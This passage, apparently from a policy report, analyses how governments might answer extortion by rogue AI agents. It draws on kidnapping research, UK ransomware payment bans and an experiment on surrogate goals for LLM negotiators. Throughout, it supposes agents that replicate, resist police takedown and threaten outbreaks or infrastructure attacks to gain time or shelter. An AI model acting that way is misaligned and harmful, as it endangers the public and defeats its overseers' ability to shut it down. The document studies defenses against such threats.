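An agent that only wants time doesn't need a lasting promise. Suppose it adds 8% to its number of copies each day and the police then remove 10% of the total, so the total slowly shrinks. If a threatening letter makes the police stop for a week, the agent grows by 71%. After they start again, they need about 19 days to shrink it to its earlier size, so the agent has gained almost four weeks even though the office has conceded nothing.

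Delay is the most plausible gain because officials only have to be worried enough to meet before taking the agent down. They can be that worried without trusting the agent or believing that it will probably carry out its threat. But they can also continue the takedown while they talk, much as police hunted extortionists while arranging fake ransoms.

A threat can also bring useful publicity, as Basayev's cesium in a Moscow park did. Ellingsen describes how a group that has already decided to attack could use publicity to shift blame. It makes a public demand that no government could meet, and after the attack some people blame the government for refusing. An agent bent on destruction might do this, but one that wanted to keep running would have little use for the attention.

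Shelter from one state looks more realistic than immunity everywhere, because a single government can control its own police and pressure its cloud companies. Ånestrand imagines that some countries would welcome rogue agents as extra labor. But an agent with useful skills could offer to work for such a state instead of threatening it. A government that took in an agent out of fear would want to get rid of it as soon as possible.

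A state sheltering the agent would also have to consider how its neighbors might respond. Global Security Review's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism in the Era of Great Power Competition* argues that fear of retaliation helps to stop states from supplying terrorists with nuclear material, and suggests that this is one reason North Korea never sold its plutonium to the highest bidder. *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* examines whether a state that did so could stay anonymous. A state sheltering an AI agent might find it easier to hide its role, since it would have no material to ship. But if the agent had threatened mass deaths elsewhere, the threatened countries would have a strong reason to look for its host. The arrangement would also leave the agent running on computers that one government could switch off.

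## Whether a policy of refusal works

An agent's gain from a threat, whether money or a few days' delay, depends on how the threatened government responds. If every government refused every demand and everyone knew it, a threat would only intensify the hunt for the agent. A government that adopts a policy of refusal accepts more risk from the current threat in the hope of receiving fewer threats later.

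The argument that a policy of refusal deters threats assumes that threateners know about the policy, believe it, and want only what the government refuses to give. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) found that all three assumptions can be false. He drew on four decades of work on hostage cases, much of it at RAND, and on a database of 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016.

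### Knowing, believing and caring

Remote tribal groups or lone individuals, some of them mentally impaired, carried out 18 of the 356 kidnappings. They probably did not know what American policy was. An AI agent could look up a government's policy in seconds, so ignorance of the policy should matter less.

But the agent would also find exceptions to a policy of refusal. The United States refuses to make concessions to terrorists, yet it lets families and companies pay ransoms, exchanges prisoners with wartime enemies, and has stood by while other governments freed prisoners to save American hostages. Jenkins thinks outsiders may see these distinctions as inconsistencies. Some terrorists have even assumed that a hostage's rescue was a cover for a secret deal. They had some reason to be suspicious, since the Reagan administration secretly traded arms for hostages.

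The third assumption fails most often. Unknown kidnappers, most of them apparently criminal gangs, carried out 118 of the kidnappings, and a gang that wants cash doesn't care whether a government or an employer pays. Other kidnappers wanted publicity or to embarrass a government by forcing it to make a life-and-death decision in public.

The kidnappers in Lebanon in the 1980s also used their hostages as protection against American retaliation, and they needed no concession for this as long as they held the hostages. A rogue agent that wants to delay a takedown is in a similar position. If an emergency office refuses the agent's demand but pauses the takedown while it studies the threat, it has followed its policy of refusal, but the agent has still gained time.

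### Evidence from kidnapping

The American policy of refusal began at a press conference in March 1973. The terrorist group Black September had seized two American diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told reporters that the government would not give in to blackmail. Hours later the group killed the two Americans and a Belgian official.

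Kidnappings of Americans did not clearly decline afterward. The database lists 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (with one year missing), 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. The average was only eight a year, so a real effect could be hard to detect. Local governments also made concessions in some prominent cases after 1973, so kidnappers still had reason to take Americans.

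Comparing nationalities doesn't reveal an effect either. Americans top the list, followed by Britons (149 cases), although both governments refuse to pay. The French (143) and Germans (108) come lower, although people generally assume their governments pay. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, which covers Western hostages taken since 2001, also found no clear link between a country's policy and the number of its citizens taken. It counted 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons.

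These counts are weak evidence of the risk to any one traveler, because nobody knows how many people from each country were in dangerous places. If there were more than 1.6 times as many Americans as French people there, the average American was safer, and the policy might be the reason.

The best evidence for refusal comes from Brandt, George and Sandler, in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They sorted countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, then used a statistical model to detect shifts in the rate of kidnappings. Between 2001 and 2013, successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. The finding also held for 1978 to 2013. Tracking groups of countries over time avoids some of the problems of comparing nationalities, but a terrorist group that grows stronger may both win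 more concessions and take more hostages, so part of the increase could have happened anyway.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Jenkins agrees that concessions seem to encourage kidnapping, and considers the evidence for this stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it. He also cites Brandt and colleagues' argument that kidnappers would have taken even more Americans without the policy.

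In the earlier example with $10 billion of threatened harm, refusing costs $10 million on average and a single payment costs $7 million in total. A government that always refuses therefore comes out ahead if its policy cuts the number of threats by more than 30%. If paying leads to 64% to 87% more threats, as estimated above, never paying means 39% to 47% fewer, which by this rough calculation is enough. The number of threats from AI agents might respond quite differently to a refusal policy, especially if sending them costs almost nothing.

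Refusal can also redirect threats to other targets. When Argentina's government refused to make concessions in the 1970s, guerrillas began kidnapping corporate executives instead, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. An agent that expected governments to refuse might likewise send its demands to power companies and hospitals.

Catching or suppressing kidnappers seems to have done more to reduce kidnapping than refusing their demands. Brazil made concessions and Uruguay did not, while in Argentina the government refused but companies paid. Kidnappings had declined in all three countries by the mid-1970s, and Jenkins attributes this mainly to the often brutal suppression of the groups responsible. In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms, but kidnapping stays uncommon because the police usually catch the kidnappers.

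A policy of refusal may leave hostages worse off. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* reports that jihadist groups freed eight in 10 of their hostages from the European Union, but only one in three Britons and one in four Americans. Hostility toward the United States may explain part of the gap. But a government that refuses to give in to a real threat should expect the threatener to carry it out sometimes.

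### Bans on paying ransomware gangs

On December 3, 2026, the British government announced that it would ban ransomware payments by hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. The ban is not yet law, and the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* places it in the forthcoming National Security Bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* reports that the announcement gave no timetable and did not explain how the government would enforce the ban. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) cites a BBC report that organizations could face fines and that the ban will also cover demands based only on stolen data.

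Britain's central government already has a policy of not paying ransoms, and the ban would extend it to other bodies. Private companies outside the critical sectors could still pay, but medium and large ones would have to report an attack within 72 hours and disclose any payment, according to CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules*.

The government opened a consultation on the plan in January 2025 and confirmed the ban that July. By June 2026, Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* was arguing that the plan had lost momentum, because the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, had not mentioned it. A gang following the plan's progress would have had good reason to doubt that the ban was coming.

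In the consultation, 72% of respondents supported the ban and 60% expected it to deter attacks on the organizations it covers (Mondaq, *The UK's Ransomware Strategy*). But at a workshop of 38 people, mostly from industry, some doubted that the ban would reduce attacks much, because most gangs attack whoever is vulnerable and British victims probably make up less than 10% of the world total (MacColl, Mott and Ellis, *Assessing UK Ransomware Policy*, 2025). MacColl told The Times that it would probably take a full ban to make criminals "sit up and take notice" (*Businesses banned from paying hackers’ ransoms to target cybercrime*, 2025).

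A rough calculation suggests that a British ban on ransom payments might do little to deter criminal gangs. If a gang gets 5% of its income from Britain, and a fifth of that comes from organizations covered by the ban, perfect compliance would cost the gang only 1% of its income, which it might never notice. An extortion letter to a government is different because the sender chooses the target, and a ban could influence that choice. But an agent that writes to fifty governments at once has little reason to leave out one that bans payment.

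Experience elsewhere provides little more evidence. According to Jenkins, Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments to kidnappers for a time, with little apparent effect. North Carolina became the first American state to ban ransomware payments by public bodies, and Florida followed in 2022. StateScoop called these laws untested that year, and no published study appears to have measured their effect since. A state official told Government Technology that ruling out negotiation helps victims concentrate on restoring their services, which is a benefit even if the law deters no attackers.

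North Carolina forbids its agencies even to communicate with the attackers. Florida's law appears to let agencies talk to them to learn about an attack or delay the release of stolen data, according to Mondaq's *Florida follows North Carolina in prohibiting state agencies from paying ransoms*. An emergency office facing a threat of future harm would need that freedom, since asking for proof and stalling are among its best options.

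Ransomware payments fell for a second year in 2025, to about $820 million, even without a general ban, and fewer than 30% of victims paid, according to Help Net Security. (Chainalysis's first total for 2024 was slightly lower than $820 million, so the company has presumably revised that total upward.) Attacks have not obviously declined in response. A record 43% of British businesses suffered a cyberattack in 2025, although that figure includes attacks other than ransomware.

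### When a city is at stake

The strongest objection to a pledge to refuse is that a government may break it when a city is at stake. As Lapan and Sandler showed for hostage-taking, threateners who foresee this have a reason to make the threat anyway.

The vow to refuse also becomes harder to keep as the threatened harm grows. With $100 billion at stake and the same probabilities as before, refusal would have to cut the number of threats by 48% to be better than paying $2 million each time. That is a slightly larger reduction than the kidnapping estimates imply. A minister facing a deadline might not consider future threats at all.

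Pennsylvania's Senate passed a bill in 2022 that banned the use of public money for ransoms except when the governor declared a disaster emergency, according to StateScoop. techUK's *Government presses on with plans to address ransomware threat* reports that some respondents to Britain's consultation on ransomware wanted exemptions for life-threatening cases. Such exemptions are humane, but an extortionist can learn from them how serious a threat has to be before the victim is allowed to pay. A gang that would have locked a hospital's billing system might attack its intensive care unit instead.

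An agent might carry out its threat even if paid, but this is a weaker reason to refuse when the threat is larger. With $100 billion at stake, a $2 million payment is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.002 percentage points. An official would have to distrust the agent's promise almost completely to conclude that paying isn't worthwhile.

Another option is to maintain a public vow of refusal while secretly giving in. In 1970, when guerrillas in Uruguay kidnapped an American official, Dan Mitrione, the US government considered paying a ransom disguised as a reward for information. The guerrillas killed him before any ransom was paid. But payments are hard to keep secret, and news of one attracts other extortionists. War on the Rocks describes how Congress sent $1 million to free ships and crews that Algerian pirates had captured in the 1790s, after which pirates from Tripoli demanded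 money too.

A more persuasive reply is that an imperfect vow can still deter some threateners. In the earlier example, an agent with a good criminal income needed at least a 30% chance of receiving $50 million to make up for being hunted harder. If it thinks the government will keep its vow nine times out of ten, it should stay quiet. A hoaxer who spends $100 to send a $2 million demand needs only a one in 20,000 chance of being paid, so the same vow won't stop him. Refusal may therefore deter the agents that have most to lose and leave the office with a larger proportion of hoaxes. Deterring those agents is a real benefit, but it will be hard to detect from the number of letters that arrive.

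### Giving the threat a harmless target

A different approach, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017 under the name *surrogate goals*, is to assume that threats will be made and try to make them harmless when bargaining fails. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, use the example of a business owner, Bob, who lets an AI agent make decisions for him. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless his agent withdraws from the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business suffers.

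Bob can give his agent an additional goal, to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on hostile advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money. She has the same chance of getting her way as before, but if the agent refuses, Bob loses nothing.

This works only if the substitute threat is harmless to Bob and as burdensome for Alice to carry out as the original. Bob's agent must give in to both threats equally often, and Alice must believe that it will. The agent also shouldn't pursue the new goal at other times, for example by campaigning against artists who burn banknotes.

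Even then, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, because both work equally well. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat. But if Alice ignored the surrogate goal, his agent would be more likely to refuse a threat that really could hurt him.

Unlike a vow never to give in, a surrogate goal takes nothing away from Alice, so she has no reason to resist it. Bob also doesn't need to work out how strong her bargaining position is. But his agent will still make concessions as often as before.

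Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat the two kinds of threat alike, in what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected by hand. Each scenario had an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend $100 on pineapple pizzas. The models could only give in or refuse, and the researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often the models gave in.

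The researchers compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught the model to answer both kinds of threat in the same way.
- A three-step procedure first asked the model whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money. If so, the model rewrote it as the corresponding ordinary threat, then responded to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation.
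- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The fresh conversation matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less willing to give in. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model in the third step cannot tell that anyone threatened to burn money, so it responds as it would to an ordinary threat.

Fine-tuning matched the responses most closely, the three-step procedure was close behind, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%, and the simple prompt by more than 10% when the model answered without reasoning first. The three-step procedure also had little or no effect on general tests of ability.

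These results come from old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Before the researchers adjusted the instructions, some models never gave in to a threat, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. A government should be cautious about letting such a model negotiate for it.

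The experiment also had no threatener, so it measured how the threatened model responded, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat. Real negotiations offer choices besides giving in or refusing, such as calling the police or evacuating a building, and it may be unclear which responses to a harmless threat correspond to these.

The first obstacle for a government facing a rogue agent would be credibility. Bob can set his agent's goals, but ministers can't make themselves care about burning money as much as about an outbreak. They could promise to act as if they did, but that would be even harder to believe than a promise to refuse the agent's demands.

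It would also be hard to find a harmless substitute that sets the agent back as much as carrying out the original threat. Starting an outbreak might take little money but lead to a hunt that destroyed the agent. A harmless act with a comparable loss might be deleting most of its own copies, which the government would welcome. If the substitute involved a smaller loss, the agent could make threats more freely. The arrangement could even help hoaxers, because someone with no means of starting an outbreak may still be able to carry out a substitute such as burning money. The government would still have to check whether the sender could have carried out the original threat.

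Surrogate goals look more useful for AI agents that negotiate for companies or public bodies. Developers can train the goals into these agents before any threat arrives, and the stakes may be small enough for both sides to test the arrangement. Surrogate goals would not protect anyone from an agent that wants to cause harm for its own sake.

### Changing the numbers

Refusal is meant to reduce the number of threats, and a surrogate goal makes some of them harmless. A government can also reduce *H* and *q* directly, whatever the threatener thinks of its policy.

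Suppose a government would receive ten threats like the one in the earlier example, each with $10 billion of threatened harm and a $2 million demand. The table compares its choices, assuming that a successful policy of refusal reduces the number of threats by 40%. The search costs $1 million per threat and lowers *q* from 0.1% to 0.02%, as before. The defenses reduce the harm by 80%.

| Response | Threats | Average cost per threat | Total |
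|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every time | 10 | $7 million | $70 million |
| Refuse, deterring nobody | 10 | $10 million | $100 million |
| Refuse, deterring 40% | 6 | $10 million | $60 million |
| Search, then refuse | 10 | $3 million | $30 million |
| Build defenses, then refuse | 10 | $2 million | $20 million, plus the defenses |
| Refuse (deterring 40%), search and build defenses | 6 | $1.4 million | $8.4 million, plus the defenses |

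With these numbers, searching saves more than deterrence does, even if the vow works as well as the kidnapping study suggests. The history of kidnapping supports this, since abductions declined where police broke up the groups responsible. Searching would have less of an advantage if it provoked the agent, or if the agent had copies that investigators couldn't find.

Of these measures, only defenses would still help if the agent attacked without warning. They also make a vow easier to keep, because a minister has less reason to pay when an attack would do less harm. At the original probabilities, a $2 million payment stops being worthwhile once the harm falls below $4 billion. Defenses could include spare equipment for power failures, early detection of outbreaks, and stocks of protective equipment.

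The drawback of defenses is their cost. In the table, they save $80 million over ten threats, while Britain's latest budget set aside £154 million (about $200 million) for cyber defense alone, according to the Cabinet Office. Threats from rogue agents could not justify that spending by themselves. But cyberattacks cost British organizations almost £15 billion a year, so preventing about 1% of that damage for one year would cover it. CNA reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also warned of a possible AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years.

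The response to hoaxes also has to be cheap enough to repeat. In the earlier example, with one real threatener among 1,000 letters, investigating every letter is worthwhile only if each inquiry costs less than about $500,000. If there are a million letters, the limit falls to about $500. NEST's practice of having specialists assess a threat before sending a search team would be far too expensive at that scale, unless cheap checks first removed nearly all the hoaxes.

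A quiet response also gives hoaxers less of the disruption they may want. If every threatening letter closes a railway station, a vow not to pay won't discourage someone who sends them for the disruption.

Records of earlier hoaxes can make later ones easier to recognize. While American and British hostages were being held in Lebanon, two con artists claimed to be in contact with the kidnappers and persuaded the Church of England to make a down payment. Jenkins had met the pair while working on another hostage's case, so he was able to warn the church. Governments could catch some repeat senders in the same way if they shared the threatening letters they received.
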